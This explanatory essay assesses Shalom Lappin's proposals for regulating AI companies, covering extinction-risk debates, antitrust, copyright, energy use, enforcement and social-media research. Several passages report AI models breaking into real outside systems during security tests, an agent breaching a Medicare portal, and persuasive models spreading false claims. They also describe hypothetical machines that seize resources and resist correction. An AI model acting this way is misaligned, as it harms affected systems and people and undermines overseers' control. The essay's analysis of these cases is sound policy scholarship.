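# Shalom Lappin's proposals for regulating AI and technology companies

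## Why Lappin puts present harms before extinction risk

Shalom Lappin is a computational linguist, a researcher who builds computer models of human language. He is Professor of Natural Language Processing at Queen Mary University of London, holds further posts at King's College London and the University of Gothenburg, and is a Fellow of the British Academy. The publication list on his Queen Mary page, *Prof Shalom Lappin*, goes back to 1976. For decades he wrote mostly about the logic of meaning (pronouns, quantifiers, ellipsis). Since about 2017, a good part of his work has been on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. His case depends heavily on what these systems can and cannot do, and he knows them from his own research.

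Lappin sets out his views on AI policy in four texts. He wrote *AI Dangers* (2017), a viewpoint in the magazine Communications of the ACM, with Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The two also wrote a 2021 Guardian article about big tech, chiefly Meta and Google. Lappin alone wrote the book *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published on 16 June 2025 according to Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025), and the essay *Terminators and Parrots*, published in the online magazine Quillette in October 2025.

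His position is that governments should regulate the companies that build AI and deal with harms already under way. They should not organise policy around existential risk, the risk that humanity perishes or permanently loses control of its future, here because of AI. The publisher's announcement of the book, Taylor & Francis' *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, gives this list of what he wants:

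- international regulation of technology companies, possibly through trade agreements, because single countries lack the resources and the powers to enforce it;
- consent and payment for copyright holders whose work companies use to train AI, and published lists of the training material;
- government policy against hate speech and disinformation (false information spread in order to deceive), in place of self-regulation, where companies set and enforce their own rules with no legal obligation;
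- attention to biased decisions by AI systems in healthcare, hiring and financial services;
- public investment in services and other kinds of work for people whose jobs AI takes over.

Taylor & Francis also count environmental damage from training AI and making its chips among the urgent problems, though no item on the list deals with it specifically.

### The 2017 argument

In their viewpoint, Dubhashi and Lappin criticize the idea of a "technological singularity", which they trace to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In this scenario, machines improve exponentially until they can correct their own defects and reprogram themselves, and then produce superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people in nearly every cognitive task. The futurist Ray Kurzweil considers this inevitable and cites as evidence Moore's Law, the long exponential growth in the power of computer chips.

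Dubhashi and Lappin reply that Moore's Law describes hardware, and that physics will eventually end the growth anyway. They grant that faster chips and more data drove the recent advances in deep learning, but say that progress in AI itself had come in irregular and often unexpected spurts rather than exponentially. Almost all the successes of the time were at narrow tasks such as recognising images, and depended on examples that people had labelled by hand, while most of the world's data has no labels. None of the algorithms improved itself in the way Good had imagined. The two also saw no short cut in copying the brain, because scientists have mapped essentially the whole wiring of a nematode worm and still understand little of how its simple brain works.

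The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the mathematician Olle Häggström had made an argument that, unlike Kurzweil's, does not depend on Moore's Law. Dubhashi and Lappin call it "more subtle". In this argument, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips keeps getting better at it, and at some point may adopt the subgoal of turning every available resource, including people, into paper clips. A harmless goal could therefore lead to catastrophe. Dubhashi and Lappin reply that Bostrom's and Häggström's books engage little with the actual state of AI. The nearest real technology was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. It had mastered Atari games and Go, but they judged it still thoroughly primitive for more complex tasks.

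That leaves a danger supported mostly by what they call "mere logical possibility". Superintelligent machines are logically possible, but so are countless other threats that nobody plans for. They argue that before society responds to a threat, it needs to estimate the risk well and understand the phenomenon behind it. Scientists know enough about climate change and CRISPR gene editing, but not about superintelligence, to assess the threat, even in numbers, and design a response. They pointed instead to the danger of job automation.

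The test is sensible, but they apply it unevenly. They write that a meaningful estimate of the singularity's probability is hard to compute and that AI is too immature for credible risk assessment. Yet in the same paragraph they make such an assessment, calling the probability "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future. Their remaining support is their report that most leading researchers agreed with them, which is also doubtful. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, which is not an exceedingly small risk.

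There is a second difficulty. Where understanding is missing, the obvious response is research to supply it. Dubhashi and Lappin half accept this. They praise *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, because it ties its concerns to real machine learning and opens a discussion of practical ways to engineer safe and reliable systems. So they never objected to safety research as such. (Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.)

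### The 2025 version

By October 2025, much of the evidence from 2017 no longer applied. Large language models learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text and are not narrow. In his Quillette essay, Lappin readily accepts this and places himself between two camps.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind released a 145-page report on safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and plan across the full range of tasks people handle. DeepMind's researchers were very uncertain about timing but found it plausible that such systems would arrive by 2030. Lappin calls this overheated. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors take the opposite view, describing language models as "stochastic parrots" that can do little more than return their training data. Lappin thinks this is plainly wrong because the models draw complex inferences from data. They spot abnormalities in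 X-rays better than doctors do, translate between languages with few digital texts, write decent code and find new proofs of difficult theorems.

Lappin thinks current AI systems lack deep reasoning and planning that carries over from one domain to another. They do worse the further a new task is from their training data, and they usually need extra training on the new domain to make up the difference. Many AI researchers had similar doubts at the time. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

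Lappin does not define general intelligence. He follows Alan Turing, who proposed a test of behaviour instead of a definition, and offers three behavioural marks. An agent with general intelligence

1. pursues goals;
2. acts of its own volition;
3. plans rationally and efficiently towards its objectives over a wide range of domains.

Lappin writes that current models have only the first of the three. None of them requires consciousness, and he criticises the philosophers David Chalmers and John Searle for tying intelligence to inner experience. Separating the two is useful because it leaves a question that experiments can address.

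It is hard to see what observation would show that a machine has volition, because a machine that persistently pursues an assigned goal could behave exactly like one that wants the goal. Volition may not matter much for safety either. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has no will of its own, but it has a goal and is good at planning, which are Lappin's first and third marks.

### The case for acting early

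Communications of the ACM printed a reply to the 2017 viewpoint under the title *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*. That title also fits the case the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. Dubhashi and Lappin answered the lectures in the Guardian. Russell agrees that general-purpose AI does not exist yet. According to the BBC's digest *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, he argues that people must plan for it if they want to keep control of their own future.

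Russell sees a flaw in the standard way of building AI, in which engineers supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The summary *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* explains that a machine cannot detect that its objective is ill-considered, and that this problem has no connection to consciousness. Lappin agrees with Russell that consciousness is irrelevant here.

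Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain how a bad objective could lead to a catastrophe. People are poor at specifying exactly what they want, as the story of King Midas illustrates. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once it stops. If it can also improve its own abilities, it may be far more capable than its makers by the time they try to correct it. Humanity would then probably have only one chance to respond correctly. This is the best answer to the 2017 test, because Dubhashi and Lappin want a mature science before a response, and that science could come too late if there is only one chance.

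Dubhashi and Lappin's test also gives no separate weight to the size of the loss. It lacks the principle summed up in the title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article written against critics who want to set existential risk aside in favour of present harms. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A small probability of extinction may therefore still deserve a good deal of work, but deciding how much requires an estimate of that probability, which they say nobody has.

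Russell and Lappin are closer in practice than their exchange suggests. Russell also sees present dangers. In a Guardian interview, *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021), he points to social media's amplification algorithms, which decide which posts reach more people, as a risk "unfolding now". In 2023 he called on governments to step in if big tech refuses to see the risks (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm*, 2023), and Lappin also wants governments to intervene.

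The philosopher Adam Bales goes further and questions the distinction between present harms and extinction risk. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) describes how disinformation, concentrated wealth and concentrated power could make each other worse until together they cause a catastrophe, without any single rogue machine. These harms are all on Lappin's list, so if Bales is right, someone who cares only about catastrophe still has a reason to support much of Lappin's programme.

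### The technical premises in 2026

Lappin's claim about his third mark, planning across domains, has weakened fastest. He claimed that models do badly on unfamiliar kinds of task. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in puzzle-like environments. When the organisation ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored close to zero. By November, an OpenAI model had a perfect score with a setup adapted to the company's models, and most of the points with the standard setup. Solving these puzzles differs from the ordinary real-world reasoning Lappin has in mind, but his claim is much harder to defend than it was in October 2025.

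The 2017 premise about self-improvement has weakened as well. As recently as July 2025, Brookings published a statement that there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents coming close to doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is a feedback loop of the general kind that Dubhashi and Lappin said did not exist, although people still run the research and the AI is not yet reprogramming itself as Good's machine would.

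On loss of control, Anthropic published an assessment in September 2026 of several incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The incidents show Russell's mechanism on a small scale. People supplied an objective, and the machine, without any volition, found an effective method and did not stop where they would have wanted it to.

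One can also interpret such events in line with Lappin's view. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, treats an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, as proof that the real danger from AI is mundane. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) draws a similar distinction in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed to a blogger who takes the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. He grants that the dangers are real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Dubhashi and Lappin drew much the same distinction in 2017 when they praised Amodei's paper and dismissed the singularity.

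But the incidents change the result of the 2017 test. Machines that overstep their instructions and do damage outside the laboratory are no longer just a logical possibility. Engineers can now study these cases to gain part of the understanding that Dubhashi and Lappin asked for, though an agreed estimate of the chance of extinction is no closer. The case for putting present harms first is therefore stronger when it is based on harms that are already certain than when it is based on what AI cannot do.

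### Does worry about extinction crowd out present harms?

Lappin also argues that people often underappreciate the acute dangers of current AI because they focus on dramatic but unlikely ones, according to the abstract of a lecture he gave in October 2024 (Queen Mary University of London, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Lecture 2*, 2024). The line beneath the title of his Quillette essay makes the same criticism of hype about AGI. This claim is independent of his claim about probability, because worry about extinction may or may not distract people from other problems, however likely extinction is.

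Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the claim holds for public opinion. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone stayed constant.

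In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18. In the second, consistent with Lappin's view, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment. That effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Across the experiments, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

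This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but it covers only what people think just after reading five headlines, and Lappin is at least as concerned with what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open its effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

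Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument "largely unsupported" when applied to governments. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since a person worried about bias will want to clean the training data, which a person worried about superintelligence may think useless. Their evidence is a handful of American examples, and one of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. But a Brookings commentary that shares Lappin's priorities also supports their conclusion. It reports that policymakers had moved away from existential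 risk by the 2025 Paris AI summit, so if the topic was crowding out others, it did not do so for long.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This gives Lappin a practical reason to emphasise present harms, but it weakens his complaint that talk of extinction takes support away from other causes, since a message that moves few people is unlikely to have that effect.

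The strongest version of the complaint is Korman's claim that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes ordinary security worse. That depends on how a few firms use their engineers' time, so neither headline experiments nor a list of statutes can test it. Lappin's proposals do not depend on whether Korman is right. For example, an author whose books went into a training set without permission has the same grievance whether or not anyone is worrying about superintelligence.

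## Binding rules for large technology companies

Lappin's case for regulation starts from the control a few companies have over the data, the platforms and most of the research. He thinks this lets commercial interest set the direction of AI. On research, he cites figures for 2022, when, according to Taylor & Francis, companies produced 32 major machine-learning models and universities produced three.

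By 2025 universities had almost stopped producing notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, counts 87 notable models from companies, one from a university and five from joint projects. The totals for the two years are not directly comparable, because the research group Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the underlying database, which now has 91 for 2022 alone. But changes in counting can hardly explain why universities produced only one model on their own in 2025.

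The counts show who can afford to train a large model, but not whether commercial interest also influences which questions researchers study. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that it does in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms improved a great deal with more data and computing power. Technology companies had plenty of both, hired the specialists and became dominant at the main conferences. The field then pursued scale, which suited the firms that owned the computers. This argument is plausible, but scale also worked extremely well, and researchers with no commercial motive might also have pursued it if someone had paid for the machines.

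### Would regulation slow innovation?

In their 2021 Guardian article, Dubhashi and Lappin answer several objections to regulating big tech. One concerns free speech on social media. Another is that rules slow innovation, which they answer by citing mRNA vaccines and electric cars, both products of heavily regulated industries.

That refutes the claim that regulation always stifles innovation. Electric cars support the stronger claim that regulation can encourage innovation, because it helped create the market for them. California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles or buy credits from companies that did, and Tesla made a good deal of money from selling credits in its early years.

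The vaccines are a weaker parallel. A drug regulator assesses one fixed product for a stated use, and a trial shows whether it works, but a language model has no single use to test and its maker may change it every few months. Governments also did much more than regulate the vaccines. They paid for research, ordered doses in advance and sped up the reviews. Both examples are also successes, and nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much.

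The vaccine example also raises a problem for Lappin, who wants less concentration as well as more regulation. BioNTech, the German company behind the first authorised mRNA vaccine, relied on Pfizer, a much larger company, to run the large trial. From the New World, a blog opposed to AI regulation, argues that compliance costs protect incumbents in AI too. It cites an estimate that one American reporting rule may take a business up to 1,140 hours of work, or about seven months of one person's time, which is a serious burden for a start-up but not for Google.

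Legislators can reduce the problem with a size threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026.

### Can companies regulate themselves?

Dubhashi and Lappin cite the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), as evidence against self-regulation. In October 2021 she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's own research had found harm to teenagers, and that its leaders knew how to make its platforms safer but put profit first. She had copied thousands of pages of internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected her account of the company's motives.

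Her testimony is strong evidence that under self-regulation only the company knows what it has found. The public learned of this research because an employee took the files. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure and for protecting whistleblowers. The testimony is less useful as a guide to AI developers in general, because Facebook depends on advertising and earns more when people scroll for longer. A company that sells subscriptions has different incentives, though not necessarily better ones.

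The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford survey. Stanford HAI also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code.

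Competition probably explains much of this. A company that discloses more than its rivals gives them useful information and gets nothing back, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to stop. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. This competitive pressure is a better argument against self-regulation in AI than any appeal to bad faith at Facebook.

### Antitrust law and the Google and Meta cases

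Dubhashi and Lappin also call for action under antitrust law, which limits monopolies and the abuse of market power. They leave open whether courts should break companies up or only restrict their conduct. American judges have since faced that choice twice with Google, and both times they decided not to break up the company.

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly, but in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. He ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution deals for six years. The ban also covers Google's AI app, Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*.

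The government appealed in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In May, Google asked the appeals court to overturn the entire ruling (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*).

The other case concerned online advertising. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, its exchange for auctioning ad space, and DFP, the software publishers use to offer that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google unlawfully tied the two. In September 2026 she ordered changes to the business but did not require a sale, which she considered "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that her order changes very little for Google's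 monopolies. The Justice Department praised the decision but said it might still appeal her refusal to order a breakup (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social networking because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The Federal Trade Commission, which had wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, appealed.

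Antitrust law has been slow. The search case took more than five years to reach a final judgment, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. The data-sharing order may still matter a good deal for AI, perhaps more than a sale of Chrome would. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that Google built its AI business on data from its dominance in search. The American Bazaar, citing Reuters, reports that companies such as OpenAI could benefit if Google has to share that data.

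### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers

In 2021 Dubhashi and Lappin wrote chiefly about Meta and Google. Stanford HAI credits 19 of the notable AI models of 2025 to OpenAI, 12 to Google, 11 to the Chinese company Alibaba, 7 to Anthropic and 3 to Meta. No single company has a monopoly on AI models, and the leaders are close together. Quartz reports from the same survey that in March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor.

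Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run the models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to customise. According to The Record, their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash. If TikTok is enough competition for Meta, a judge could easily find that American AI companies face enough competition too.

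The supply of computing power is far more concentrated. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. AI Now also points out that Microsoft backed OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. The newcomers therefore weaken the claim that a few firms monopolize models much more than the claim that a few firms control the computing power everyone else needs. A case about chips and cloud computing would require different evidence from one about social media, and possibly different defendants.

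More competition would also not resolve much of Lappin's complaint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba are commercial companies too, and companies under more pressure to win customers might give the public benefit even less weight. Public funding for university computing would address this problem more directly than antitrust law, since it would let researchers choose projects with no obvious buyer.

### Copyright and lists of training material

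Lappin describes consent from copyright holders as the minimum requirement. Taylor & Francis' announcement of his book doesn't specify a rate of payment, a rule for models that companies have already trained on unlicensed work, or how detailed the lists of training material should be. Companies could easily list the collections they used, but a list of every work could run to billions of entries.

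The largest copyright settlement so far gives authors only part of this. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a deal requiring Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. According to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), copyright owners had claimed 91 percent of the books. But an earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal and that Anthropic had done wrong by getting millions of them from pirate websites.

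The money is therefore compensation for piracy. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys a copy of each book may train on it without asking the author, which is what Lappin wants to prevent. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* (2026) points out that the deal also sets no precedent for other companies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people or groups have appealed against the deal.

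Some owners are already asked for consent and paid. In May 2025 the New York Times licensed its content to Amazon for training. A newspaper of that size can negotiate, but a novelist or a blogger usually can't, and a company can't negotiate with millions of them one by one. Radio stations handle a similar problem by paying collecting societies, which divide the money among musicians. A similar system for AI training would compensate owners at a tolerable cost, but it would make consent much less individual than Lappin's wording suggests.

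European law puts the burden on the copyright holder. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, companies may copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template for this summary, developers list the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, the top tenth of domain names by volume. An author can learn from the summary that a company scraped a certain website, but not whether it used a particular book.

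California has also required a public summary of training datasets since January 2026. Both laws take up Lappin's idea of transparency, but neither gives authors the list they would need to claim payment.

### Electricity, water and emissions

Training GPT-4, which the announcement calls "ChatGPT-4", reportedly took about 50 gigawatt hours of electricity. Taylor & Francis compare this with the yearly use of thousands of American households, and the comparison is right. A US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt hours a year, so

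50,000,000 kWh ÷ 10,500 kWh ≈ 4,800 households.

The announcement also puts the consumption of chip factories at up to "100 megawatts per hour", which misuses the unit, because a megawatt already measures the rate of energy use. The intended figure is presumably a steady 100 megawatts, or 876 gigawatt hours over a year. That is enough for about 83,000 households and more than 17 times the figure for training GPT-4, though a factory makes chips for many customers.

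Within months of a model's release, answering users' questions can use more energy than training the model did. Stanford HAI cites an estimate of 21.9 watt hours for a medium-length exchange with GPT-5 on its high setting. At that rate, about 2.3 billion exchanges would use as much electricity as training GPT-4 did. By the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, close to New York state's peak demand. The water needed to run GPT-4o for a year may exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people.

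Emissions also vary widely between models. Stanford HAI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 produced 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against 597 tons for DeepSeek v3. Emissions depend on efficiency, training time and the source of the electricity, so companies have some choice in how much damage they do. But outsiders have to estimate most of these numbers because developers publish so little. Compulsory reporting would be a natural first step. The EU AI Act partly introduces it by requiring developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use and show regulators the figures on request, but it doesn't limit that use.

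### Enforcement across borders

Dubhashi and Lappin want trading blocs (groups of countries with common trade rules, such as the EU) and international agencies to act together to make up for the weakness of single states. The trade agreements in Lappin's book are attractive because they can include penalties. A government that breaks one may lose some of its access to a market, whereas it can ignore a declaration of principles without penalty.

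In *Digital disruption*, Jones (2023) finds that new digital trade rules strongly protect source code and algorithms and commit governments to letting data flow freely across borders, but do much less about competition, personal data or the accountable use of AI. Some of these rules could obstruct Lappin's programme, since a company might cite them when a regulator asks to inspect its source code. A country could also challenge another's AI law at the World Trade Organization as an unnecessary barrier to trade.

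Jones attributes the imbalance largely to lobbying and to technology companies' easier access to trade negotiators. She cites their spending of €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. The 2022 agreement between Britain and Singapore is one sign of change. It was the first to recognise a need for cooperation on problems such as bias and algorithmic transparency, but this falls far short of penalising companies that ignore the rules.

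Lappin leaves open who would bring a case and against whom. Trade agreements bind governments, so one country would have to accuse another of failing to control its companies. Many of the most important companies are American, and the United States has been using trade pressure to oppose other countries' taxes and rules on them. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

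A large trading bloc may not need an agreement to bind these companies. Jones describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU standards elsewhere because running several versions of a product is difficult. LinkedIn, for example, would probably change its algorithms worldwide to meet European rules. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the EU's own law and are the closest measure yet to what Lappin wants.

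It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies had disclosed hacking by their AI agents. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which are much closer to Lappin's main concerns.

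American states have also acted without waiting for international agreement. Congress declined to block state AI laws, and Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which partly addresses the problem Haugen exposed. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state requirement of its kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These rules bind the largest companies, but legislators wrote them mainly to address catastrophic risks.

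## Disinformation, hate speech and the use of personal data

The new American state laws apply to the makers of AI models and barely cover social media, which was Dubhashi and Lappin's main concern in 2021. They attribute the harm to the way platforms make money. Platforms collect personal data about their users, use it to find the people most receptive to a message, and promote extreme content because it raises advertising revenue. Both a shoe company and someone trying to sway an election can use this service.

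By 2025 Lappin had added AI-generated text and deepfakes to his concerns. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images or recordings of things that never happened. In Taylor & Francis' announcement of his book, he warns that people may soon struggle to tell fact from malicious fiction. He says the shared beliefs that hold a public together would then give way to "doubt, recrimination, and chaos".

According to the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, most people accept natural selection or the history of the Holocaust because they trust scientists and historians, and institutions such as the traditional press taught them whom to trust. Beliefs that depend on this trust are fragile, and Leiter argues that the internet removed the institutions that guided it. If he is right, much of the damage came before generative AI, and software that detects deepfakes would do little to repair it.

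### Does extreme content pay?

The GWU Program on Extremism says in *The Coming AI and Extremism Threat* that platforms resist limits on extremist content because they depend on attention. Campaigners often say the same, and George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. Their browser extension hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the control group, so a platform that removes toxic posts can expect to lose some money.

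This incentive is limited because advertisers dislike appearing beside offensive material. That gives platforms an economic reason to remove it, as the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, told a parliamentary committee. The most profitable posts are probably those that make people angry without scaring off advertisers.

Twitter's amplification algorithm favoured angry posts. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what it showed 806 users in February 2023 with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Anger was already common in the chronological feed, where 52 percent of political tweets expressed it, but the share was 62 percent among the political tweets the algorithm chose. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 38 percent of political tweets in the chronological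 feed and 46 percent of those the algorithm chose. Users did not prefer the algorithm's selection of political tweets.

### What feeds do to their users

Around the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, some of whom were given a chronological feed for three months. Those given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 users in which cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable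 effect on attitudes.

One result seemed to directly contradict Dubhashi and Lappin, because people with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The timing of the experiment may explain this. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. The ordinary feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual.

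Later researchers studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help and did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 US campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in their feeds. On a 100-point scale, users became about two points warmer towards the opposing party if they saw fewer of these posts and about two points colder if they saw more.

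In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched it off did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

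This asymmetry may explain the null results of 2020, since the participants had used the algorithm for years before anyone turned it off. It also suggests that a chronological option is not enough to undo the harm.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small group while everyone else's stayed the same. They can't show what would happen if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, and politicians and newspapers stopped writing for the old one. They can also miss rare cases, because a few people radicalised among millions would not show up in the averages from an experiment of this size. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, in *Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation* (2026), has no doubt that the online world has changed the domestic terrorist threat.

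The commercial part of the 2021 account is therefore well supported, but the political part is less so. Feeds can shift attitudes, usually only slightly, and none of these experiments shows that they turn ordinary users into extremists.

### Targeting, chatbots and deepfakes

A chapter in *Disinformation, Misinformation, and Democracy* (2025) calls the algorithmic targeting of voters "frighteningly effective", but experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the message matters more than the targeting. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point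 of attitude change. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and those claims were more often false.

There is some contrary evidence. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Without personal information about its opponents, GPT-4 did about as well as humans. With basic facts such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. But the study is much smaller, so the link from personal data to political influence remains the least certain part of Dubhashi and Lappin's mechanism.

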